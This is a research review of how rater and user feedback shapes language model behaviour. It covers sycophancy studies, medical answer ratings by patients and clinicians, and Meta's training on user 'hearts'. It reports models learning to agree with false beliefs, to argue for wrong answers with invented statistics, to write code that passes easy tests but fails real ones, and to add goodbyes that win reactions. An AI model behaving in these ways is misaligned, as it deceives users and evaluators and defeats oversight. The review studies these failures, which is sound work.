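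"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's early ratings on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A simple statistical model using only these features predicted raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favored truthful answers, but GPT-4 judged which answers were truthful, and its mistakes would have made truthfulness look less important than it was.

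Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote three kinds of reply to a user who believed one of them. Some replies bluntly said the user was wrong, some said so and explained why, and some agreed persuasively. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeable reply above the blunt correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable one higher 45% of the time. Paid raters, who could not look anything up, also mostly preferred the explained correction to the agreeable reply, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

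The 95% figure sounds worse than it is, because a bare correction isn't a very good answer. The agreeable replies were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and used a reward model to pick the best. The raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the experiment measured whether a convincing falsehood could fool them rather than whether they liked being told they were right.

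Training on ratings didn't always make sycophancy worse. Selecting answers with Claude 2's reward model made an earlier Claude less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the assistant became more biased in its feedback towards what the user liked and repeated users' mistakes more often, but it was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage began.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training will increase agreement with a false belief. Let p be the share of answers that agree with the belief before training, and assume that the other answers correct it. With the ideal model described earlier, where λ is the strength of the drift penalty and r the reward,

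change in the share that agree = p(1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) / M_all.

M_agree, M_correct and M_all are the averages of e^(r/λ) over the agreeing answers, the correcting answers and all answers, respectively. If the assistant almost never agrees with the false belief, p(1 − p) is close to zero and training has little agreement to amplify. Light training shifts the assistant toward whichever kind of answer has the higher average reward. Under heavy training, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average reward.

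Suppose half of an assistant's answers correct a false belief, and each gets a reward of 1. The other half agree with the belief; 95% of these are clumsy and get 0, while 5% are charming and get 2. Agreeing answers average only 0.1, so the ratings seem to favour the truth. Light training (λ = 1) reduces the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 33%, but stronger training (λ = 0.2) raises it to 88%, nearly all of them charming. A developer who tested the assistant only after light training would conclude that it was learning not to agree with false beliefs.

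Shapira and colleagues trace such differences in reward to raters who favour agreement. In their experiments, higher rewards for agreement were common and changed behaviour in every set-up they tried. Their theory explains how training strengthens a tendency the model already has, but not where that tendency came from.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of sycophancy by testing 13 versions of models from five families, including versions from before, during and after the training that turns a language model into an assistant. They asked multiple-choice questions and put pressure on the models in two ways. In the first, the question came with a claim, such as "I think the answer is B". Models fresh from pretraining, which had not yet been trained on anyone's ratings, already shifted towards the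 claim, and they shifted further if it came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. They may have learned this from text in which experts are usually right.

In the second test, the user objected to the model's answer without giving a reason. The pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, while every model that had been trained further gave up more of them. The final versions abandoned over half of the correct answers they had held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. But this tendency appeared as soon as developers had fine-tuned the models on example answers, before any training on preferences. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, while in OLMo 2, another model from the Allen Institute for AI, each further stage made it worse.

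Ratings are therefore only one source of sycophancy, and training on them can reduce it, depending on the data and method. The models Yao and colleagues tested were mostly small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and answered with a single letter. A model that reasons before it answers might behave differently.

### Warmth without agreement

Not every preference for a kind answer is a bias. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticize studies of sycophancy for not testing how people perceive the answers, even though flattery depends on how somebody takes it.

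In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) distinguish deference, which means changing one's judgement to suit the user, from receptiveness, which means showing that one has understood the user's view while remaining free to disagree. They took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and used only replies that told the poster they were. A language model rewrote each reply to be more receptive without changing the verdict, and 200 people compared the two versions.

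People preferred the receptive versions. Rewriting replies by Reddit users, which were often harsh, raised their quality rating by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale. Rewriting replies by AI models raised theirs by only 0.13 points, probably because most were already receptive. Sympathy for the poster does not explain the preference, because the gain for rewritten Reddit replies was larger, at 1.66 points, among participants who agreed that the poster was in the wrong. Length does not explain it either, because the rewriting barely changed it.

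Common tests for sycophancy would have penalised these better replies. The tests count signs such as validation, indirectness and a positive tone, and among replies that told the poster they were wrong, the resulting score correlated with receptiveness at 0.64. A developer who trained an assistant to lower this score could make it colder without making it more independent. If two replies give the parent the right dose of medicine for a feverish toddler, a rater is right to prefer the warm one to the curt one.

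Warmth and deference tend to rise together. Isley and colleagues measured deference by describing the same quarrel from the poster's point of view and from a neutral one, and checking whether the model's verdict changed. A score of 0.5 means no bias towards the poster. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash started at 0.47 and 0.49, so they showed no sign of taking the poster's side. When the researchers told them to be more receptive, the scores rose to 0.56 and 0.54. When the models reached a verdict first and then rewrote their reply, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50, and the replies were still much more receptive. Isley and colleagues also cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warmer can make them more likely to confirm users' false beliefs.

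A single rating of the whole answer can't separate warmth from deference. If raters reward warmth for good reasons and the warmer answers are also slightly more deferential, the assistant will learn some deference as well. The participants were also reading advice to strangers. People reading advice about their own quarrels may be less happy to be told they are wrong, even kindly.

### Training that hides mistakes

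The experiments so far show that raters respond to cues and that training can strengthen those cues. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a more serious possibility, that ordinary training of a model makes people worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model got a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers hired 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could see the passage while deciding. In the programming task, a model wrote a short program to solve a problem, and ten students with experience of the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program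 and write their own tests. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

The researchers first trained models with about 7 billion parameters to imitate good examples, then used reinforcement learning, without telling the models to mislead anyone. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated the raters, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

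Raters then judged answers to 250 questions per task from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases, but everything else changed:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' errors, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
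| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions. In the first row, raters ended up wrong more often than chance. Their errors also rose more than their approval did. If the model's accuracy stayed about the same, raters must also have rejected more of the correct answers.

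Wen and colleagues read the answers to see how training had changed them. Before training, the model's arguments for a wrong answer often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were consistent and backed by invented statistics or selective quotations. The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate parts and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on running tests. Wrong programs from before training usually failed a rater's first test, while those from after training often passed all the rater's tests. In one example, the later program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one.

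Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the training, so a few gullible people didn't cause it either. The models had probably not reached the limit of their ability, because when the researchers rewarded them for correctness instead, their accuracy improved and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

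The conditions favoured deception, however. An ordinary reader needs about a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens, so nobody could have read the whole passage in three minutes. The raters therefore depended heavily on the model's argument, and a better argument for a wrong answer was bound to fool some of them. Companies that let raters search the web and take their time, as Nvidia does, should see a smaller effect. The models were also small and are now old. A stronger model would get more of these questions right, leaving fewer wrong answers for raters to catch, but it could probably argue for those answers more persuasively.

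The programming result is less direct evidence about ratings, because the reward came from two easy tests instead of from people. Still, the tests were a fair substitute for raters, since their results correlated with the raters' judgements at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between raters (0.63). The finding also applies to the newer practice of using software to grade an assistant's code. If the tests are too easy, a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem, and a person who checks the code with similar tests won't notice.

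All the raters were competent readers or programmers, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the raters' skill or time limit. A specialist who knew the subject might have caught many of the mistakes that a teacher or student missed in three minutes.

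## How patients, lay readers and clinicians judge medical answers

Medicine offers the best test so far of whether raters judge answers as the people using the assistant would, because patients and clinicians have rated the same answers. Researchers who did not recruit patients often used lay readers, people without medical training who rate answers to someone else's question.

Much of this research tested models that are now old. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (Wang, RW and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 286 studies published between 2023 and July 2025. Of these, 88% looked at ChatGPT and only 3% at Claude. In about 30% of the studies, people took part only to rate answers or to supply human answers for comparison.

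### Answers to strangers on a forum

In the best-known comparison, Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where physicians answer the public, and compared the physicians' replies with those of an early ChatGPT. Three clinicians gave the chatbot higher scores for both quality and empathy. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, point out that these clinicians had also co-written the study and did not rate accuracy. The chatbot's replies were also much longer, with a median of 211 words against 52 for the physicians. Patients did not rate the replies, so the study left open whether they would have agreed with the clinicians.

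Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, showed 65 of the same questions, with their answers, to 1,454 American adults. Each person read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer from 1 to 5 for quality and empathy. Among people who knew the true author, the chatbot's answers averaged 3.94 for quality and 3.30 for empathy, while the physicians' averaged 3.22 and 2.58. These lay readers, like the three clinicians, rated the chatbot's answers higher, though again nobody checked the answers for errors.

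Research assistants then coded the wording of each answer without knowing who had written it. The physicians' answers seemed much more rushed (2.42 on a three-point scale, against 1.11 for the chatbot's). The chatbot did more to acknowledge feelings, reassure the patient and respond to details in the question. Ruben and colleagues warn that physicians who write anonymously to strangers may not write as they would to their own patients.

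### When patients and clinicians rate the same answers

Patients and physicians sometimes prefer the same answers. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) used 100 questions from a German website where specialists answer patients, which GPT-4 also answered in August 2023. Sixty-four patients rated GPT-4's answers as more useful than the specialists' (4.04 against 2.98 out of 5) and more empathetic. Fifteen other physicians, three from each of five specialties, also preferred GPT-4's answers and rated them as more correct (4.51 against 3.55). Training on these patients' ratings would have favoured the answers that the physicians thought more accurate.

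Physicians and patients disagreed about accuracy when ChatGPT's answers were compared with stronger ones. *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 263 questions from a Chinese handbook on inflammatory bowel disease, a group of chronic gut conditions. Specialists had written most of the handbook's answers for publication. In September 2023 the researchers put the questions to GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4. Three specialists and three patients then chose between the two answers to each question and scored both. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 48.4% of their 1,578 choices, and both groups found ChatGPT more complete. But the physicians thought the handbook was more accurate, while the patients thought ChatGPT was.

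A likely explanation is that the patients took completeness as a sign of accuracy. Across all six raters, completeness and accuracy scores for ChatGPT's answers had a correlation of 0.76. However, the physicians' preference on accuracy was statistically weak (P = 0.02, in a study that ran many tests), while the patients' was much clearer. All three physicians also co-wrote the paper and may have recognised the handbook's style. The empathy results are harder to use because Yan and colleagues write that patients found the doctors' answers more empathetic and physicians saw no difference, but the overall averages they report slightly favour ChatGPT.

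Ruben and colleagues describe a similar split in a small 2024 study by Ye and colleagues. Seventeen rheumatology patients rated a chatbot's answers about as highly as physicians' answers for completeness, readability and overall preference. Four rheumatologists rated the chatbot's answers lower on all three.

Patients are not always more lenient raters than clinicians. For *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues, a team from Chinese hospitals, obtained 4,257 records of messages between cancer patients and the 17 oncologists who treated or advised them. In May and June 2024 they gave GPT-4 the patients' side of each exchange. Three other oncologists and a panel of 20 cancer patients rated GPT-4's replies and the original oncologists' replies. The researchers separated education, such as explaining a scan,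 from medical decisions, such as choosing a treatment.

The patient panel found 78% of physicians' replies about education at least moderately trustworthy, and the same share of the chatbot's. For replies about decisions, the figure was 93% for physicians and 51% for the chatbot.

The oncologists' judgments don't fit the explanation that patients noticed the chatbot's mistakes. On decisions, the oncologists found errors in 3.1% of the chatbot's replies and 2.0% of the physicians'. On education, where patients trusted both equally, they found errors in 7.6% of the chatbot's replies and 4.9% of the physicians'. Bai and colleagues report a significant difference in accuracy for decisions and none for education, but by their own counts the gap on education is larger and statistically clearer.

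More probably, the patients noticed that GPT-4's advice didn't fit the person asking. People who write to their own oncologist often leave out their treatment history because the oncologist already knows it. GPT-4 didn't have that information and had no way to get it. When a patient with a history of breast cancer reported persistent back pain, for example, GPT-4's answer attributed the pain to muscles or joints, whereas an oncologist would have considered whether the cancer had spread.

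The two panels also disagreed about empathy. The table shows the share of replies that each panel rated "great" or "excellent".

| Panel | Education: physicians | Education: chatbot | Decisions: physicians | Decisions: chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologists | 6% | 76% | 30% | 47% |
| Patients | 62% | 57% | 70% | 17% |

The oncologists may have given the chatbot credit for adding comforting remarks and lifestyle tips. Bai and colleagues suggest that patients struggled to find the important information in its long replies. Patients are better judges of whether a reply feels caring, so this result is a reason to doubt studies in which clinicians rate empathy for them. But it comes from only one panel, whose members each rated more than 400 records without pay, and none of the messages was their own. The researchers removed the chatbot's disclaimers but didn't change its style, so the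 patients may have guessed which replies came from a machine.

### Newer models

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 30 questions from AskDocs. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The study is very small, the lay people were about 25 years old on average, and most of the physicians were still in specialist training. The scores below are out of 5.

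| Quality | Who rated it | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | Physicians | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | Physicians | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Trustworthiness | Lay people | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Clear steps to take | Lay people | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Ease of understanding | Lay people | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Lay people's trust scores followed the same order as physicians' accuracy scores, but barely differed between models. Their scores for clear steps also followed that order, with much larger differences. The order was reversed for ease of understanding, and GPT-5, which physicians rated most accurate, was the hardest to read. A developer relying on lay ratings would therefore have chosen GPT-5 for clear steps but Gemini for ease of understanding.

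These are averages for whole models, and lay trust was a less consistent guide to individual answers. Its correlation with physicians' accuracy scores was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.12 for Claude and 0.03 for GPT-5. Correlations based on 30 questions are imprecise, so the differences between models may be due to chance. The researchers asked all three models to be concise and capped the length of Claude's answers, which could have lowered Claude's completeness score.

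### Inaccurate and harmful answers

A more worrying possibility is that people approve of a bad medical answer and act on it. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this in three experiments with 300 lay people. Their paper, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, was published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where physicians answer patients, and had a language model answer them as well. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the model's answers, and the researchers classed 44% as low in accuracy.

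In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, but rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5. In the second, they rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers for validity, trustworthiness and completeness. They also said they were likely to follow the advice, even when it was potentially harmful or would send them for care they didn't need. The low-accuracy answers averaged 40 words and the doctors' 47, so length can't explain the high ratings.

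The result is less damning than the title suggests. An answer counted as low in accuracy if three of the four physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it accurate, so some of these answers may have been defensible. The physicians did not grade the doctors' answers in the same way, and some of those were badly written, including one that began "2 difficulties with: this question." Lay people also rated the AI's high-accuracy answers above the doctors' answers and its low-accuracy answers about level with them, so their ratings seem to have partly tracked accuracy. Similarly, Nahar and colleagues found that Americans rated correct answers above invented ones.

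In Armbruster and colleagues' study, physicians marked 16 of GPT-4's 100 answers as potentially harmful, mostly for recommending too much or too little treatment or for explaining too little. (They marked the website specialists' answers more often.) The physicians scored the marked answers 3.84 for correctness on average, and the rest 4.62. The patients found the marked answers just as useful and empathetic as the others. Armbruster and colleagues call this alarming and note that spotting the problems took specialist knowledge, such as knowing that gallstones larger than 3 cm raise the risk of cancer.

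But the physicians did not agree about harm either. Three of them reviewed each answer, and two marked the same answer as harmful only once. If their 17 marks had been placed at random, about one answer would have received two. The marked answers' lower scores for correctness do not prove that the physicians agreed, because one of the three could have caused the drop alone by scoring a marked answer about 2.3 points lower than usual. The patients therefore missed dangers that most of the physicians also missed or did not consider dangerous. The researchers had also asked patients whether an answer would have helped them, not whether it was safe.

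### What a label changes

People also rate the same text differently depending on who they think wrote it. Ruben and colleagues told some participants the truth about the author and misled the others, which produced four groups.

| Score out of 5 | Chatbot's answer, labelled "chatbot" | Chatbot's answer, labelled "physician" | Physician's answer, labelled "chatbot" | Physician's answer, labelled "physician" |
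|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 3.94 | 4.19 | 3.10 | 3.22 |
| Empathy | 3.30 | 3.65 | 2.33 | 2.58 |
| Trust | 3.58 | 3.94 | 2.76 | 3.12 |

The "physician" label raised trust by 0.36 points, whoever had written the answer. The chatbot's answers scored 0.82 points higher than the physicians' under either label, a difference more than twice as large as the label's effect. People gave the highest scores to chatbot answers they believed a physician had written.

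The size of the label effect is uncertain because the researchers kept only people who correctly reported which label they had seen and passed two other checks. The final sample had 978 people who saw the "physician" label and 476 who saw "chatbot". If the groups started out equal, many people who saw "chatbot" must have failed the checks. Those who remained may have paid more attention to the label than ordinary readers do.

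Other studies also found that people judge an answer partly by who they think wrote it. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, lay people trusted accurate AI answers more if they thought a doctor had given them, and medical experts rated AI answers higher when they did not know the source. Ruben and colleagues cite an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which a chatbot's reply made people feel more heard than a person's did, but only when they did not know who had written it.

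Labels indicating an answer's source probably do little damage to ordinary training data. A rater who compares two of an assistant's answers knows that both came from a machine, so any dislike of machines affects both equally and doesn't change the choice. Labels matter more in contests between chatbots and physicians, where raters who work out which answers came from the chatbot may favour one side. They also matter for satisfaction scores, which a company could raise by adding "reviewed by a doctor" to an answer without changing the advice.

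### Whether experts settle the matter

If patients can't judge accuracy, experts could rate the answers instead. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested how well this works in mental health. They wrote messages from imaginary users about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and addiction, and collected 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes with a detailed scoring guide, then separately scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

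The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters. A value of 1 means perfect reliability, and a value below 0.40 is conventionally considered poor. The values ranged from 0.09, for how clearly an answer stated the limits of an AI, to 0.30, for how well it reflected what the user had said. The value for correctness was 0.20.

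Averaging over several experts helps. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With all eight qualities pooled, a single psychiatrist's ratings had a reliability of 0.27. Three psychiatrists' combined ratings reach 0.53, and about eight psychiatrists would reach 0.75, which counts as excellent. For the quality of stating an AI's limits, reaching 0.75 would take more than 30 psychiatrists.

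But averaging makes sense only if the experts are estimating the same thing, and interviews suggested that these three psychiatrists were not. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Another cared most about whether the user would seek help, and saw a safe but cold answer as a failure. The third put cultural context first, wanted every answer to remind users that they were talking to an AI, and gave 92% of the answers a 2 for stating limits. Of the answers that the first psychiatrist gave a 4 on that quality, the third gave 96% a 2. Hiring more psychiatrists would not settle whether an assistant should include the reminder, which in Coyne's terms is a question of policy or authority, not evidence.

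The psychiatrists disagreed more where mistakes could matter most. Their scores differed from their average by 0.60 points on answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They disagreed about as much on answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations as on those about suicide. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different levels of risk and disagree about how directive an AI should be in a crisis.

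These differences are only about half a point on a five-point scale, so the low reliability overstates how much the psychiatrists disagreed. The intraclass correlation falls when answers are similar in quality, because there is less real difference to detect, and four modern models may often have given similar answers. It also falls when some raters are stricter than others, although, as with the PRISM scores, a uniformly stricter rater would still make the same choices between answers.

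Physicians' ratings can also be unreliable outside psychiatry. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, the average of the five physicians' ratings had a reliability of 0.49, which implies about 0.16 for a single physician's ratings.

Experts can agree almost perfectly when the answers differ greatly in quality. Krichevsky and colleagues used 70 questions that hospital staff, nearly all of them physicians, had sent to a drug information service in Hannover in 2023. The service's answers typically took half an hour to two hours to prepare, and a senior physician approved each one. GPT-3.5 answered the same questions in seconds. Three evaluators, with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience, preferred the service's answer in 97% to 100% of cases.

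The three evaluators largely agreed on which answer was better, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.94. They agreed less on which answers contained factual errors, with an alpha of only 0.49. The most experienced evaluator found errors in 56% of ChatGPT's answers, while the other two found them in 46% and 33%. Some of the errors were serious. ChatGPT described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative.

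The evaluators had also written the study, and they recognised the chatbot's answers at least 99% of the time, so a shared distrust of chatbots could have contributed to their near-perfect agreement. In both this study and the one by Ayers and colleagues, the chatbot wrote at least twice as much as the physicians. Clinicians preferred its longer answers in replies to the public, but the physicians' answers were rated higher when the questions were technical and the physicians had taken time over them, so length alone does not explain the ratings.

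The contrast between drug advice and psychiatry suggests that a few experts can reliably choose a good answer over a poor one. They are much less reliable at ranking two fairly good answers or at saying exactly what is wrong with an answer. As assistants improve, developers will more often need those finer judgements to train them.

### Which judgements patients can make

Patients don't need medical knowledge to tell whether they could follow an answer or whether it felt kind. The cancer study suggests that clinicians may misjudge whether patients find an answer kind.

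Patients are also well placed to judge whether an answer fits their needs. In *Between Knowledge and Care*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 Chinese patients with type 2 diabetes who already used AI for advice. Out of 10, they rated its convenience at 9.05 but its personalisation at 5.62 and its psychological support at 5.10. Seven physicians who assessed answers from four AI systems also found the emotional support weak. The patients had not scored the same answers, so this is not a direct comparison, but they had noticed two of the same faults from their own experience. The bowel disease handbook provides a further hint, as it clearly beat ChatGPT on the 20 questions, mostly about emotional matters, that patients had helped answer.

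Patients are much less able to judge whether a medical claim is true, whether advice could cause harm, or whether an answer leaves out something they didn't know to ask about. The diabetes patients asked about doses and drug effects without knowing which other drugs or illnesses might matter, and the physicians found the AI systems weak on medication. Chen and colleagues call it a "fluency illusion" when polished wording makes an answer seem more authoritative than its medical content deserves.

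Patients can judge one part of completeness, whether an answer covered every question in the message, and physicians can judge another, whether it missed a warning sign. Bai and colleagues gave the first definition to their panel of patients and the second to their panel of oncologists, which may be why only the patients found the chatbot's replies on decisions less complete than the physicians' replies.

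A single overall score combines these judgements. In the bowel disease study, overall quality correlated almost equally with empathy (0.84) and accuracy (0.84), so a reward model trained on patients' overall scores would learn their opinions of both the medical facts and the tone. These results support Coyne's proposal to split a rating into parts, with patients judging clarity, kindness and fit, and several clinicians judging accuracy and harm.

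## Training on users' thumbs, hearts and choices

Paid raters follow the company's guidelines, while users judge answers by their own aims. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, argues that raters therefore teach a model what researchers want, when the aim should be to serve its users.

User reactions are also free, and a company that trains on them can expect happier users who come back more often. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, add that reactions could help an assistant adapt to each person. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, note that users now ask about subjects that they often know but raters may not. Programmers asking about a bug are more likely to have that knowledge than patients asking about a rash.

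### Who reacts, and when

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, can press and hold a message to give it a heart. About one message in 1,000 gets one. The rest include excellent answers, wrong answers and answers that nobody finished reading, so the lack of a heart is almost no evidence of a particular answer's quality.

Hearts are also unevenly spread. Han and colleagues found that they are more common in recommendations, personal writing and conversations where people bond with the AI, and that people often leave one to end a chat on a warm note. Nie and colleagues saw similar habits among people chatting with Meta's AI characters, who often ignored a clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed. They also tended to react at the end of a conversation, when replies are full of thanks and good wishes. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied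 a lot between tasks such as romantic role-play and making images.

A reward model can be misled when users give hearts more often in some kinds of conversation than in others. Suppose users give hearts to three in 1,000 comforting messages but only one in 1,000 answers about tax. A model that predicts hearts can do fairly well just by recognising the kind of conversation, without learning what makes a tax answer good. An assistant trained against it might then get a higher score for a tax answer by making it sound comforting.

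### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with users returning. They checked whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, controlling for factors such as how many messages each user sent on that first day. When the share of messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower.

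This is only a correlation. People who like the assistant from the start may both leave hearts and return, in which case winning more hearts wouldn't make more people return. Ten percentage points is also far larger than the average of 0.1%. Even if hearts made people return, the largest increase Meta achieved, from 0.1% to 0.128%, would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

A million randomly chosen messages would contain about 1,000 hearts, too few to learn much from. Han and colleagues therefore built a set of a million examples, 10% of which had hearts. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to predict the label.

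When given one later message with a heart and one without, the resulting reward model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. The researchers also used it to score ten versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 requests. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tried each version on users. This is strong evidence that Meta could predict whether an update would increase or reduce hearts, at least for versions that had not been trained to get them.

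The 85% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the two messages came from different conversations and recognising a friendly goodbye would often be enough to tell them apart. Han and colleagues tested whether a model trained on reactions to single answers can rank two answers to the same request. They took Anthropic's early helpfulness ratings, kept one answer at random from each pair and labelled it as chosen or rejected. Accuracy fell by only about 3% compared with training on full pairs. But every request in that test was equally likely to carry either label, so the topic didn't help predict the label, whereas with hearts it helps a lot.

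The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. It sometimes gave proper refusals low scores, because users rarely send a heart after a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward to offset the low scores.

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter assistant. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward model, trained on raters' choices, and 0.3 to a safety reward model. They differed in the weight given to hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. During training, the assistant wrote four answers at a time and learned from the best-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions and collected at least a million messages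 for each.

| Measure | Hearts weight 0 | Hearts weight 0.1 | Hearts weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Answers that broke safety rules | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Reasonable requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller increase is about 97 extra hearts per million, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 187. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent, although one user can leave many hearts.

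Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score mean little because only the gaps between scores matter. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.25 implies that raters would prefer the answer from the version without hearts about 56% of the time, which is a real but modest loss. Safety also got slightly worse, by about the same amount at both weights. In their introduction, Han and colleagues still describe both as maintained, which is a generous reading of these figures.

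Training on hearts made the assistant more cheerful. Its answers were about as long as before but had more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, so the assistant learned to write things like "Bye! Sending Love!" The version that gave hearts less weight said goodbye to a user who had just said hello. When another user typed gibberish, the version with the higher weight said goodbye in every reply.

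This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. Adding a goodbye doesn't make a conversation good, even though good conversations often end with a goodbye and a heart. Adding one may even have inflated the result. If the assistant asks fewer questions, so that a conversation earns one heart in eight messages instead of ten, hearts per message rise by 25% although the user is no happier. Counting hearts per conversation would avoid this. The live test also didn't measure whether people came back, so the link between hearts and retention remains untested.

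### Why Meta's character team stopped short

Nie and colleagues tested five signals from users of Meta's AI characters: hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written comments, and whether the user continued chatting within ten minutes. Thumbs-up and continued chatting looked promising. In a small study, models that predicted them ranked successive versions of the characters much as a reward model trained on paid ratings did. User reactions therefore carry some of the same information as paid ratings.

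Nie and colleagues nevertheless concluded that these signals were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Because users withhold the thumbs-up until they get a concrete answer, the thumbs model scored a wordy answer higher than a useful question. It also gave high scores to the flattery that surrounds goodbyes. The models could perform well by recognising the task instead of judging the reply, and they gave too much weight to how pleased the user had seemed a turn earlier.

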